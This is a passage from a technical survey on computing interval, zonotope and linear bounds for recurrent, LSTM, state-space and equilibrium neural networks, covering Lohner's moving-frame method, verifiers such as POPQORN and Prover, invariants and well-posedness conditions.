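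The parallelepiped method can give very loose bounds even where an ordinary box works well. Let W have rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6), so its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.3. Because W has no negative entries, the ordinary box is as tight as a box can be, and with fresh inputs of ±ε its radius settles at 10ε. In the parallelepiped method's own coordinates, the input at step t enters with radius ε/0.3ᵗ. In the original coordinates, the enclosure roughly triples at each step, since 0.9/0.3 = 3, and its radius is about 84,000ε after ten steps. With Lohner's method, the radius settles at about 11.4ε.

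An orthogonal frame cannot degenerate in this way. Its inverse is its transpose, and no row of |Qᵀ| sums to more than √n in n dimensions, so converting a fresh box with equal sides to the frame's coordinates widens it by a factor of at most √n, however many steps have passed. However, the old set no longer fits exactly, because it is a parallelepiped and the method encloses it in a rectangular box. The entries of R above the diagonal measure how much this adds.

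The size of the enclosing box depends on the order of the matrix's columns. The first axis of Q points along the first column, and each later axis keeps only the part of its column that is perpendicular to the earlier ones. Lohner therefore sorts the columns by decreasing length before factoring. For example, a parallelogram with edges (1, 0) and (10, 10) has an area of 10. Taking the short edge first encloses it in an upright rectangle of 11 by 10, while taking the long edge first gives a tilted rectangle of about 14.8 by 0.7, with an area of 10.5.

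Berz and Makino's blunting method adds a multiple of each column of Q to the matching column of the parallelepiped frame, which widens the frame's sharp angles. With small multiples it behaves like the parallelepiped method, and with large ones like Lohner's. Nedialkov and colleagues compared it with Lohner's method on linear differential equations and found that neither was clearly better. They do not know how to choose the multiples well.

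### How fast the moving box can grow

The method works over many steps because R is triangular. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so replacing every entry of R with its absolute value does not change the spectral radius, and so ρ(|R|) = ρ(R). The same equality need not hold for W.

The method also produces frames with good directions automatically, because repeating the step WQ(t−1) = Q(t)R(t) is simultaneous iteration, a standard algorithm for computing eigenvalues. *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's* (Nedialkov and Jackson, 2001) uses this connection to prove that if W is invertible and its eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes, ρ(|R(t)|) tends to ρ(W), so the enclosure grows or shrinks in the long run at the rate of the true states. When the dominant eigenvalues are a complex pair, as in most rotations, Nedialkov and Jackson prove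 only that ρ(|R(t)|) is eventually at least ρ(W). They rely on examples to argue that the error is normally not much larger than that of a solver without intervals.

Revol quotes their bound for a matrix of the form W = P⁻¹ΛP, where Λ is diagonal and the columns of P⁻¹ are eigenvectors of W. The starting box contributes at most

cond(P) ρ(W)ᵗ w(0)

to the widths after t steps. The condition number cond(P) = ‖P‖‖P⁻¹‖ is 1 if the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have equal length, and it grows as they become more nearly parallel. Revol's own bound for a fixed frame contains (cond(P)ρ(W))ᵗ instead. The condition number then counts at every step rather than once, which can turn a decaying bound into a growing one.

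The rate in this bound is right, but the constant can be too small. Let W have rows (0.9, 1) and (0, −0.89). W is already triangular, so without column sorting the frame never turns, and Lohner's method reduces to the ordinary box iteration. With eigenvectors of length 1, cond(P) is about 1.7, so the formula bounds the width after 50 steps by about 0.012 for a starting box of width 1. The method gives a width of 0.226 in the first coordinate, while the tightest box has a width of 0.006. The two eigenvalues have nearly equal magnitudes and opposite signs, so their contributions cancel in Wᵗ but add up in |W|ᵗ. Sorting changes the frames and might help, but Nedialkov and colleagues do not know how to include it in the analysis.

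### Six maps that defeat the method

These results concern one matrix applied repeatedly. In a network with activations, the derivatives change from step to step, and for changing matrices the method's overestimation can grow exponentially. Kühn gives an example with a cycle of six maps of the plane that returns every point to where it started: shear along the x-axis by one unit, undo the shear, stretch x by a factor of 2, shear along the y-axis, undo that shear, and undo the stretch.

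The cycle starts with the square from −1 to 1. The first shear makes it a parallelogram, which Lohner's method with sorted columns encloses in a rectangle tilted by 45°. Undoing the shear distorts this rectangle, and the next enclosure runs from −1 to 1 in x but from −2 to 2 in y. The stretch turns it into a square from −2 to 2. The second shear and its reversal double the x side in the same way, and undoing the stretch halves it. The cycle ends with a square from −2 to 2, twice as wide as the true set. After 1,000 steps, the enclosure is too wide by a factor of about 10⁵⁰.

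Kühn's remedy is to store a zonotope instead of a single box. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric set formed by adding line segments, such as a parallelogram or a regular hexagon in the plane. If the segments are the columns of a matrix A, a linear update turns A into WA, and adding a new box appends n columns. Neither operation causes wrapping, but the matrix grows at every step, so some columns must regularly be replaced with a box that encloses them. Replacing large segments too often makes the bounds grow exponentially again.

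Kühn therefore keeps the columns in m blocks of increasing size. With two blocks, the method adds new errors to the small block and wraps only that block into a box at each step. Once the small block outgrows the large one, the method wraps everything into the large block and empties the small one. These full wraps become rarer as the large block grows. For m blocks, Kühn proves that the overestimate after t steps is at most of order exp(c t^(1/m)) for some constant c, which grows more slowly than any exponential when m is above 1. The proof assumes that the new errors and all products of successive update matrices stay bounded, and Kühn leaves open whether it extends to rounded arithmetic.

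Storage and computing time grow in proportion to m, which is typically between 3 and 15. With ten blocks, the radius on the six-map cycle grew by about 10⁻¹⁰ per step over 1,000 steps, which is the least possible when every step adds a fresh error of 10⁻¹⁰. CRAFT, the verifier that Müller and colleagues built for equilibrium networks, also moves its zonotopes to a new basis to keep them small.

### Revol's experiments

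Revol compared these ideas on random matrices of size 10 × 10 and 100 × 100, all with ρ(W) below 1 and ρ(|W|) above 1. Before final adjustments, the well-conditioned matrices had condition numbers of about 10² and the ill-conditioned ones about 10¹⁰. In half of the matrices the entries had similar sizes, and in the other half they spanned up to ten orders of magnitude. Revol tested Lohner's method, the ordinary box, and fixed frames from the QR factorisation of W and from its singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that W stretches most. The times below are ranges over the four kinds of matrix.

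| Method | Time, 10 × 10 | Time, 100 × 100 | Behaviour of the widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box | 8–9 ms | 14–16 ms | diverge |
| Fixed frame | 15–33 ms | 36–158 ms | diverge |
| Lohner's method | 16–18 ms | 61–80 ms | diverge |
| k steps at once | 2–5 ms | 5–7 ms | converge |
| Affine arithmetic | 8.2–8.8 s | 71–77 s | converge for 10 × 10, diverge late for 100 × 100 |

All the coordinate methods diverged rapidly after about 30 to 50 steps, and uneven entries sped up the divergence. Before that, the ordinary box did best on well-conditioned matrices with even entries, and Lohner's method did best on ill-conditioned ones. The singular value frames helped in the first steps if the entries were uneven. Lohner's method needs a new factorisation at each step, so its computation per step grows like n³ rather than n², but in dimension 100 it took only four to six times as long as the ordinary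 box.

The divergence of Lohner's method is surprising, since ρ(W) is below 1 and the theory predicts bounded widths. Revol omitted Lohner's column sorting, but very preliminary tests with sorting also diverged. A more likely cause is the recurrence that Revol prints for the method. It takes each new frame from the factorisation of R(t)Q(t), whereas Nedialkov and Jackson factor WQ(t). The orthogonal factor of R(t)Q(t) is only the latest turn of the frame, and the frame is the product of all the turns so far. For the shrinking rotation, the printed formula keeps the frame at 45°, and the box grows by a factor of 1.27 per step. For real eigenvalues of distinct magnitudes, the turns approach the identity, apart from sign changes, and the iteration becomes that of the ordinary box. If Revol's code follows the printed formula, the experiments did not test Lohner's method. Revol attributes the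 weak results of the fixed frames to the extra interval operations needed to change coordinates, and these may have contributed here too.

Bounding k steps at once was the fastest and most reliable method. If ρ(W) is below 1, the powers of W tend to zero, so ρ(|Wᵏ|) is below 1 for some k. The interval iteration then converges if k steps are treated as a single update with matrix Wᵏ. For the shrinking rotation, k = 2 is enough, because two steps turn by 90°, which maps upright squares to upright squares. Revol's digital filter needs k = 10. Revol calls the method ad hoc, however, and it requires a fixed linear update. With ReLU, the matrix for k steps depends on which neurons are active at each step.

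Gambill and Skeel's logarithmic multiplication is a related method for matrices that change from step to step. It multiplies the matrices in pairs, then the products in pairs, and so on, before applying the result to the box. Kühn tested it on a 30° rotation with a shrinking factor known only to lie between 0.97 and 0.98. Over 5,000 steps, the method did not reproduce the decay of the true states, though it did much better with rotations of 27° and 33°.

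Affine arithmetic represents each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared error symbols, so it can cancel errors that two quantities have in common. In Revol's tests it took about 500 times as long as Lohner's method in dimension 10 and about 1,000 times as long in dimension 100, where it only postponed the divergence because the small leftover terms still grew exponentially.

### ReLU, tanh and uncertain slopes

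For the update h ← σ(Wh + Ux + b), the matrix of derivatives is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the activation at each neuron. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so D is known exactly as long as every neuron's input keeps one sign over the whole set. The moving frame then works as it does for a linear network. Inactive neurons make DW singular, which would make the parallelepiped method fail, but Lohner's method still works.

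If a neuron's input can have either sign, its slope may lie anywhere in [0, 1], and each entry in its row of [J] becomes an interval from zero to the full weight. This uncertainty acts along the neuron's own axis, but the box is aligned with the axes of the frame, so enclosing the uncertainty in the box causes wrapping again.

The shrinking rotation shows how much this can loosen the bounds. With ReLU applied after each update, no bias or input, and a starting square from −1 to 1, the true states still move at least 10% closer to the origin at every step. The centre stays at zero, so both neurons remain undecided. The midpoint of [J] is W/2, and the frame turns as before, but the uncertain slopes widen the box. Even in the tighter order, which computes WB before multiplying by the slopes, the radii are multiplied by 0.9 when the new frame is aligned with the axes and by 1.35 when it is tilted.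 The radii therefore grow by about 10% per step on average, and after 50 steps the enclosure runs from about −130 to 130.

The ordinary box does far better here. After the first step its upper bounds follow W⁺, whose spectral radius is 0.64, and after 50 steps they are below 10⁻⁷. Both enclosures are sound, so one can run both methods and intersect the results. Revol recommends running both for linear iterations.

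Part of the loss comes from the mean-value form. For an input v between −a and a, it bounds ReLU(v) between v/2 − a/2 and v/2 + a/2. But ReLU(v) is never below v/2, so the band from v/2 to v/2 + a/2 also contains it and is half as wide. Using this band reduces the error that each undecided neuron adds, but the method must still wrap that error into the frame.

Smooth activations are easier to handle when the set is small, because their slopes then hardly vary. In the earlier two-neuron tanh network, with weight rows (1.2, −1.44) and (1, −1.2), the ordinary box saturates however small it starts. With a starting radius of 0.001, the slopes vary by less than 0.00001, and Lohner's method brings the radii below 10⁻⁷ within two steps. If the starting set is the full square between −1 and 1, the slopes range over [0.02, 1] and [0.05, 1]. The first enclosure then has radii of about 3.4 and 1.6 in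 its tilted frame, so it reaches well beyond the range of tanh.

For smooth updates, the uncertainty in the slopes is proportional to the size of the set, so the added error is proportional to its square. Kühn followed the Hénon map, a quadratic map of the plane, for more than 33,000 iterations with 15 blocks, but from a starting radius of only 10⁻¹⁴. An undecided ReLU adds an error proportional to the size of the set itself, so starting with a smaller set does not reduce the growth factor while the neuron stays undecided. Revol's preliminary tests with interval matrices suggest that even a little uncertainty in the matrix can make the bounds much wider. With intervals a thousandth as wide as the entries, the widths became several million times those for the exact matrix in fewer than five steps.

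Continuous-time recurrent networks and neural ODEs, whose states follow a differential equation, are closer to the problems for which Lohner designed his method. In *Under the Hood of a Stand-Alone Lagrangian Reachability Tool*, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2019) built a solver around the method with deep recurrent networks in mind. They apply the moving frame to the matrix of derivatives of the solution with respect to its starting point, rather than to the state. They sort the columns by the lengths of the set's edges, which depend on both the frame and the radii. From the resulting interval matrix, they compute how far a ball of starting states can stretch, in a norm that they adapt as the solution moves.

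The solver was a work in progress, and none of its test systems was a neural network. It gave tight enclosures for two systems with two variables and one with twelve, but on the other models the enclosures blew up. Gruenbacher and colleagues had chosen a low-order integration scheme to keep large systems tractable, and concluded that they would have to raise the order.

Zhang and Yap leave the QR step out of their own differential equation solver. They use the logarithmic norm, also called the matrix measure, which can be negative and bounds the rate at which two solutions move apart. A ball of states shrinks as it passes through a region where this norm is negative, and rotation does not widen a ball.

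## Bounding recurrent networks over finite sequences

Most verifiers for recurrent networks keep the original coordinates. They fix the sequence length, unroll the network into a feedforward one and apply methods developed for feedforward networks. As Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) describe in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, unrolling a network with n recurrent neurons over T steps adds (T − 1)n neurons, and exact verification can take time exponential in the number of neurons. For all but short sequences, verifiers therefore compute bounds, either by enclosing the state in a new box at each step or by propagating linear bounds back from the output to the inputs.

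### Lines carried back to the inputs

A linear bound expresses the final score as a weighted sum of the inputs. The activations stand in the way, so the verifier replaces each one with two straight lines, one above it and one below it over the interval that its argument can take. To bound a score from above, it then works backwards:

1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden state.
2. Replace each activation with its upper line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative.
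3. Substitute Wh + Ux + b for the argument of the activation. The result is a weighted sum of the previous hidden state plus a term in the current input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only inputs and the starting state remain.
5. Maximise over the input boxes. A coordinate with coefficient c that may move by ε adds |c|ε.

The absolute values come last, after terms with opposite signs have cancelled. Bounding k steps of a linear network at once has the same advantage.

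Take a network with two neurons and the update

h₁ ← ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + x + 2)

h₂ ← ReLU(x)

The network starts from zero and reads two inputs, x(1) and x(2), each anywhere in [−1, 1]. Its score is h₁ after the second step. After the first step, h₁ is x(1) + 2, which lies in [1, 3], and h₂ lies in [0, 1]. Interval bounds treat these ranges as independent, so they allow h₁ − h₂ to be anything from 0 to 3 and place the score between 1 and 6. But h₁ reaches 3 only when x(1) is 1, and then h₂ is 1 too. The difference h₁ − h₂ actually stays between 1 and 2, so the true score lies between 2 and 5.

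The linear bound keeps x(1) as a symbol. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. The argument of the last ReLU is always positive, so the score is h₁ − h₂ + x(2) + 2. Since h₂ has a negative weight, the upper bound uses its lower line:

score ≤ x(1) + 2 − x(1)/2 + x(2) + 2 = x(1)/2 + x(2) + 4 ≤ 5.5

Using the upper line for h₂ gives a lower bound of x(1)/2 + x(2) + 3.5, which is at least 2. Half of x(1) cancels, and the range shrinks from [1, 6] to [2, 5.5]. The remaining slack comes from the lines bounding the one undecided ReLU.

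A network without activations needs no such lines, and the bound is exact for inputs that vary independently. If the input is unknown but the same at every step, adding up its coefficients over the steps before taking absolute values also removes the dependency loss. With activations, interval bounds are sometimes tighter than linear ones. For h₂, the lower line alone allows −1/2, while the interval correctly gives 0. DeepPoly, which several verifiers build on, therefore stores an interval for each neuron along with its linear bounds.

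The amount of computation grows quadratically with the length of the sequence. To draw the lines, the verifier needs an interval for every neuron at every step, and computing tight intervals requires a separate backward pass for each step. The pass for step t crosses t steps, so T steps require T(T + 1)/2 crossings, each with a product of two n × n matrices. The box rule crosses each step once and uses only matrix-vector products. For 100 steps, the backward passes make 5,050 crossings and the box rule makes 100, and each backward crossing takes about n times as much computation.

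### Lines around ReLU and tanh

If the argument of a ReLU lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the best upper line joins the two endpoints of the graph and has slope u/(u − l). Lin and Hong use the same slope for the lower line, which passes through the origin. The vertical gap between the lines is −lu/(u − l), which equals a/2 for the interval [−a, a]. If the argument cannot change sign, ReLU equals either 0 or its argument, and there is no gap.

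For tanh, the bounding lines depend on where the interval lies. For positive inputs the curve bends downwards, so a tangent lies above it and the chord between the endpoints lies below it. For negative inputs the tangent lies below and the chord above. If the interval extends well to both sides of zero, the chord crosses the curve, so the upper line instead starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve further right, while the lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve further left. On [−1, 1] these lines are 0.11 apart, compared with 0.5 for ReLU. On [−3, 3] the gap for tanh is 0.65, so the relaxation loosens quickly as the intervals grow.

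### Products in LSTM gates

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second state, the cell c, which it updates along with h:

c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ g

h(t) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t))

Here ⊙ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gates f, i and o are sigmoids of weighted sums of x(t) and h(t−1), and g is the tanh of such a sum. Each coordinate of a gate lies between 0 and 1 and sets the fraction that is kept of the value it multiplies.

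Multiplication is the new difficulty in bounding an LSTM, but intervals handle it easily, because the product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) used this rule to train LSTM text classifiers with IBP, so that replacing words with similar ones, such as "films" with "movies", provably could not change the answer on a large fraction of test examples. Certified training gave 75% adversarial accuracy on both IMDB, a set of film reviews, and SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The method also covered convolutional and attention-based models, so this overall figure does not measure how well interval bounds work in LSTMs in particular. Interval bounds also ignore the fact that all the gates depend on the same h(t−1) and x(t).

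Linear bounds keep that connection, but they need planes above and below the curved surfaces σ(x)tanh(y) and σ(x)y, where σ is the sigmoid. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first verifier of this kind that gave guarantees for LSTMs as well as plain recurrent networks. It uses gradient descent to search for the planes for every product in the network. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) found this search too slow for speech, so their verifier, Prover, replaces it with another method.

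To find a lower plane Ax + By + C, Prover samples 100 points in the rectangle of possible arguments. A linear program chooses A, B and C to minimize the total gap while keeping the plane below the surface at every sampled point. The plane may rise above the surface between samples, so Prover computes the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount. The largest violation must occur at a corner or at a stationary point, either on an edge or inside the rectangle. For σ(x)tanh(y), finding the interior stationary points requires solving a polynomial of degree four. For σ(x)y, no interior points need checking, because the surface bends up in one direction and down in another at each of them.

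The plane with the smallest gap may not give the best final bound. Prover therefore also samples from the four triangles formed by the rectangle's diagonals, which gives five sound planes per product. Any weighted average of sound planes is also sound, and Prover tunes the weights by gradient descent on the margin that must be proved positive. In a worked example with a single LSTM cell, this raises the lower bound on the margin from −0.11 to 0.01, which is enough for a certificate.

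### Numbers from 2019 and 2020

Ryou and colleagues compared POPQORN and Prover on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They cut each image into seven slices, which an LSTM with 32 hidden units processed in order. When only the first slice could change, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image on average. Prover took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 with tuned ones, and both versions certified larger perturbations than POPQORN. All three methods certified smaller perturbations for early slices than for late ones, because an error in the first slice passes through every later step.

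When each pixel could change by up to 0.01, Ryou and colleagues certified 91% of 100 correctly classified images cut into four slices, but 63% of those cut into seven. The time per image rose from 14.5 to 32.1 seconds. Width mattered much less, since they still certified 95% of images with four slices and 128 hidden units. Tuning helped most in deep networks, raising the certified share from 65% to 95% for three LSTM layers and four slices.

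Prover was also the first verifier to certify realistic speech classifiers. It was tested on recordings of spoken digits, which averaged about 15 steps. Using single planes, it certified 86% of the correctly classified recordings when the perturbation was 90 decibels quieter than the signal (about 1/30,000 of its amplitude), and 70% when it was 80 decibels quieter. The classifier squares frequency components and takes logarithms before the signal reaches the LSTM. When Ryou and colleagues replaced linear bounds with intervals for only these operations, the shares fell to 61% and 20%.

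### Splitting undecided neurons

Lin and Hong (2026) start from POPQORN's bounds and do further computation only when these fail to prove the label. Their verifier then picks an undecided neuron at some step and splits the problem into two branches, one where the neuron's pre-activation is at least zero and one where it is at most zero, so that ReLU can be represented exactly in each. The verifier recomputes all later intervals and the final bounds in each branch, and certifies the input only if every branch passes. A branch that fails can be split again.

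In the two-neuron example above, splitting on the argument of h₂ gives one branch where x(1) ≥ 0 and the score is x(2) + 4, and another where x(1) ≤ 0 and the score is x(1) + x(2) + 4. The largest score in both branches is 5, which is the true maximum. To get 5 in the second branch, the verifier must apply the restriction x(1) ≤ 0 when it maximises. The formulas that Lin and Hong print maximise over the full set of inputs, which would give 6 in that branch, worse than the bound of 5.5 before the split. Keeping the smaller of the old and new bounds would at least hold the bound at 5.5.

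Splitting every undecided neuron would double the number of branches with each neuron. Lin and Hong therefore rank the undecided neurons by applying a gradient-based version of SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among the quantities that contributed to it, to the hidden states. They keep the five neurons that contribute most to the correct class's score and split them in order of time. An early split narrows the intervals at every later step, so some of the later neurons may no longer need splitting. The verifier makes at most 31 splits, the number in a full binary tree of depth five.

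For tanh and sigmoid, no split makes the linear bounds exact, and zero is not always the best place to split. For LSTMs, Lin and Hong split at the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides.

The experiments used plain recurrent networks on CIFAR-10 images cut into sequences and on MNIST digits recorded as pen strokes. For each of the first 50 samples in each set, the perturbation radius allowed at each step, measured in Euclidean norm, started at 0.005 and rose in steps of 0.001 until the unrefined bounds failed. The table shows how often refinement succeeded at that radius, totaled over networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden units.

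| Data | Steps | Recovered with ReLU | Recovered with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 89 of 140 (64%) | 93 of 150 (62%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 62 of 147 (42%) | 76 of 150 (51%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 47 of 150 (31%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 47 of 150 (31%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| MNIST strokes | 30 | 54 of 150 (36%) | 58 of 150 (39%) |
| MNIST strokes | 35 | 38 of 150 (25%) | 36 of 150 (24%) |
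| MNIST strokes | 40 | 37 of 150 (25%) | 26 of 150 (17%) |
| MNIST strokes | 45 | 19 of 150 (13%) | 31 of 150 (21%) |

These rates measure the share of near misses that refinement recovered, not certified accuracy. A recovered sample may have gained as little as 0.001 in certified radius, and the samples include images that the network misclassifies. The rates still clearly decline with sequence length, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error when more steps contribute to it. Wide networks fare worse for a similar reason. With 128 hidden units, refinement recovered between three and six of 50 stroke samples for ReLU and between none and three for tanh.

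On small LSTMs that read MNIST images, refinement recovered 112 of 176 failures (64%) with two steps, 89 of 200 (45%) with four and 42 of 200 (21%) with seven. Each step adds four gates to relax.

Run time grows with sequence length even without refinement. It grows faster with refinement because every split requires new bounds for all later steps in both branches. Refinement was slower than the plain bounds at every length. Tanh networks took longer than ReLU networks because the verifier must draw new lines in each branch. SHAP scores also take longer to compute for longer sequences, but they are computed only once per sample, and checking branches takes most of the time.

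### Keeping first and later states together

A split handles one undecided ReLU by cases, while a hybrid zonotope can store all the cases at once. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope in which some segments contribute either endpoint but no point between them, and linear equations may constrain the segments' coefficients. It represents the graph of a ReLU on an interval around zero, which consists of two line segments, exactly with one two-valued coefficient.

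Zhang and Xu use these sets for closed loops, in which one recurrent network models a physical system and another controls it. They store the set of pairs (x₁, x_t) of a first state and the state it leads to, rather than only the possible states at step t. The update needs similar pairs, since each layer takes as input both its own previous state and the current output of the layer below. Combining these two sets freely would include pairs whose halves come from different first states. Zhang and Xu make the two sets share their coefficients, so both halves of a pair come from the same first state.

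If x₁ in the set of pairs (x₁, x_t) is restricted to the allowed starting states, the remaining values of x_t form the reachable set. Restricting x_t to a dangerous region instead gives all the starting states that end up there after t steps, from which one can reconstruct the unsafe trajectories.

Each undecided ReLU adds one two-valued coefficient, four continuous coefficients and three equations. Zhang and Xu's main example models two carts joined by springs, with four neurons in the model and eight in the controller. The running total of undecided ReLUs was 3, 5, 6 and 9 for steps 2 to 5. The nine two-valued coefficients at step 5 allow up to 512 combinations. Checking whether the reachable set meets an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer program at every step, which is hard in general.

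When Zhang and Xu cap the number of two-valued coefficients, they can represent only some ReLUs exactly. To choose which ones, they first compute an interval [l, u] for every neuron at every step, then score each undecided ReLU by −lu/2, the area of the triangle that encloses its graph. They represent the highest-scoring ReLUs exactly and replace the others with their triangles. Raising the cap can only shrink the computed set, which becomes exact once the cap reaches the number of undecided ReLUs. The demonstrations show that the method keeps correlations, but they stop at step 5 and so don't show that it scales to long sequences.

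### Invariants for unlimited length

These bounds only cover sequences up to the length the verifier has unrolled. Longer sequences can be covered with an invariant, which is a set that contains all the starting states and that the update maps into itself for every allowed input. By induction, the set contains every later state, so the verifier only has to check a single step.

A box can be an invariant if the interval iteration converges, for which ρ(|W|) < 1 suffices. For tanh, the box from −1 to 1 is always an invariant for starting states within it. Other shapes can be invariants even when no box is. For example, no box works for the earlier ReLU network with weight rows (1.2, −1.44) and (1, −1.2) if it can start anywhere in the unit square. Any box that contains the square also contains a point (u, 0), where u is the box's largest first coordinate, and the update sends this point to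 (1.2u, u), outside the box. But the trapezoid with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1.2, 1) and (0, 1) is an invariant, because the update maps all of it onto the segment from (0, 0) to (1.2, 1), which lies inside the trapezoid. Checking this single step is enough to bound the states at all later steps, whereas the box bounds grow by 20% per step.

Finding an invariant is the hard part, and in general no algorithm can always do it. Jacoby and colleagues restrict the search to bounds that grow linearly with time:

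α(t − 1) ≤ h(t − 1) ≤ β(t − 1)

for each recurrent neuron, with constants α and β to be found. For instance, if a neuron computes h ← ReLU(h + x) from zero with x in [−3, 3], then β = 3 works, because each step adds at most 3. This proves that h stays below 16 for five steps. To check such a bound, their tool treats the previous state and the time t as ordinary inputs to a feedforward network of about the original size, and asks a standard verifier whether one step can break the bound.

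A binary search finds the constants for a single recurrent neuron. When a layer has several recurrent neurons, tightening the bound on one can invalidate the bound on another, so Jacoby and colleagues use a mixed-integer program to find all the constants together. The program covers every time step up to a chosen maximum, but only one layer at a time.

On a small speaker-recognition network, the tool answered a query over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a verifier based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues then posed 2,850 robustness queries of 2 to 20 steps on six networks, each with about 220 neurons but only two to eight recurrent ones per recurrent layer. The tool proved 1,919 of them (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds. It proved fewer at longer lengths because the bounds keep widening while the true values typically do not. The method is fast on long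 sequences, but it does not give one fixed set that contains the states at every future step.

*A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) states that later searches may apply the update repeatedly, up to a depth limit, to try to reach an invariant, as in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025). Such a search proves nothing about sequences of unlimited length unless it finds an invariant.

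Stability theory can guarantee in advance that the states stay bounded. A network is input-to-state stable if the size of its state is at most a term that depends on the starting state and fades over time, plus a term that depends on the largest input. In *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021) collect conditions on the weights that ensure this stability for several architectures, including LSTMs, and enforce them with a penalty during training.

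The guarantee may not give a tight set, so Bonassi and colleagues estimate the reachable outputs by sampling. They simulate many random runs and take the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains all the outputs. By their formula, about 3,000 runs are enough for 99.9999% confidence that a new random run has less than a 1% chance of leaving the set. This holds for a fixed number of steps and for inputs drawn at random, so an adversary may still find an input that drives the output outside the set.

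### State-space models

In state-space models such as Mamba, an architecture for long sequences, a suitable recurrence makes an invariant easy to find. The matrix that multiplies the state is diagonal, so each coordinate evolves separately. Humphries and Midgley study the form

h(t) = a h(t−1) + (1 − a) c(t), with a = exp(−λΔ)

where λ is a positive constant, and the network computes the timescale Δ > 0 and the target c(t) from its input. Since a lies between 0 and 1, the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the target. If the targets never exceed M in absolute value, the interval from −M to M is an invariant for sequences of any length.

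Wrapping cannot occur in this recurrence because the matrix is diagonal and has no negative entries. Interval arithmetic can still make the bound too loose by ignoring dependency. If a can take any value in [0.9, 0.999] and interval arithmetic treats a and 1 − a as unrelated, the radius follows r ← 0.999r + 0.1M and converges to 100M instead of M.

A similar cancellation limits how far a perturbed input can move the state. Suppose two runs start from the same state in [−M, M], their targets stay within [−M, M] and differ by at most η, and their timescales differ by at most a factor e^δ at every step. Humphries and Midgley prove that the states never differ by more than

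E = η + 2M(e^δ − 1)

The change in timescale alters a by at most (e^δ − 1)(1 − a). The error after a step is therefore at most a times the old error plus (1 − a)E, which is again a weighted average and cannot exceed E. An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues uses the difference in Δ rather than the ratio, and it grows linearly with sequence length unless Δ has a positive lower bound. For small δ, no bound that depends only on M, η and δ can improve on E by more than a factor of about 2.

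Humphries and Midgley trained two small models, each with two Mamba blocks, on one day of stock-market orders. In the model with timescales confined to a fixed range, a certificate built on the earlier kind of bound was tighter than theirs for at most eight steps. At 5,000 steps, without using the lower end of that range, it was about 540 times as loose as theirs. In the model with Mamba's usual timescale function, it was looser at every length and about 20,000 times as loose at 5,000 steps. In that model, the certified lower bound on Δ was as small as 10⁻²¹, too small to help. These results hold in exact arithmetic. With single-precision numbers and a perturbation of 10⁻⁶, rounding errors in the first model could exceed the certified change in about half of the coordinates.

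A bound that does not grow with time can still be very loose. For perturbations of 10⁻⁶, the certificates for whole blocks were between 300,000 and 3.2 million times as large as the changes that gradient attacks found. The recurrence accounted for a factor of at most 39, while the output gate and the final projection, which involve no iteration, together contributed a factor of 98 to 147. Most of the slack arises because the certificates hold for every possible input and take the worst case over a box at each stage. When Humphries and Midgley followed small perturbations around one known input, the bounds came within a factor of 12.7 of the changes the attacks found.

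## When an equilibrium layer has a single solution

An equilibrium layer outputs a solution of z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), so its output is well defined only if this equation has exactly one solution. For a given input x, Ux + b is a fixed vector c. A matrix W is well-posed for the activation σ if z = σ(Wz + c) has exactly one solution for every vector c.

### No solution, or several

A single ReLU neuron with weight 2 can have no solution or two, depending on its bias. The equation z = ReLU(2z + 1) has no solution, because the right side exceeds z for every z ≥ 0. The equation z = ReLU(2z − 1) has two, z = 0 and z = 1. In general, z = ReLU(az + c) has exactly one solution for every c if and only if a is below 1. That solution is 0 if c is negative and c/(1 − a) otherwise.

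An equilibrium layer with tanh always has a solution because tanh is bounded, but it may have several. For example, z = tanh(2z) has the solutions 0 and about ±0.957.

The spectral radius of W does not determine whether the layer has a single solution. The matrix with rows (1.2, −1.44) and (1, −1.2), which made boxes grow in earlier examples, has spectral radius zero, but for c = (−1, −6) the ReLU equation has two solutions, (0, 0) and (5, 0). The output of a network with these weights would depend on where its solver starts. If the equation has no solution, any solver will fail, whether it is Broyden's method or Anderson's, which *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes as a popular recent choice.

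Three conditions on W rule out these failures. The proofs all use the fact that σ is nondecreasing with slope at most 1, so if two arguments of neuron i differ by vᵢ, its outputs differ by θᵢvᵢ for some θᵢ between 0 and 1.

### Contraction

A contraction multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a constant below 1, so repeating it converges to its only fixed point from any starting point. Since σ never increases the difference between two inputs, the update is a contraction in the Euclidean norm if ‖W‖ is below 1. The same holds for the maximum norm, where ‖W‖ is the largest row sum of |W|.

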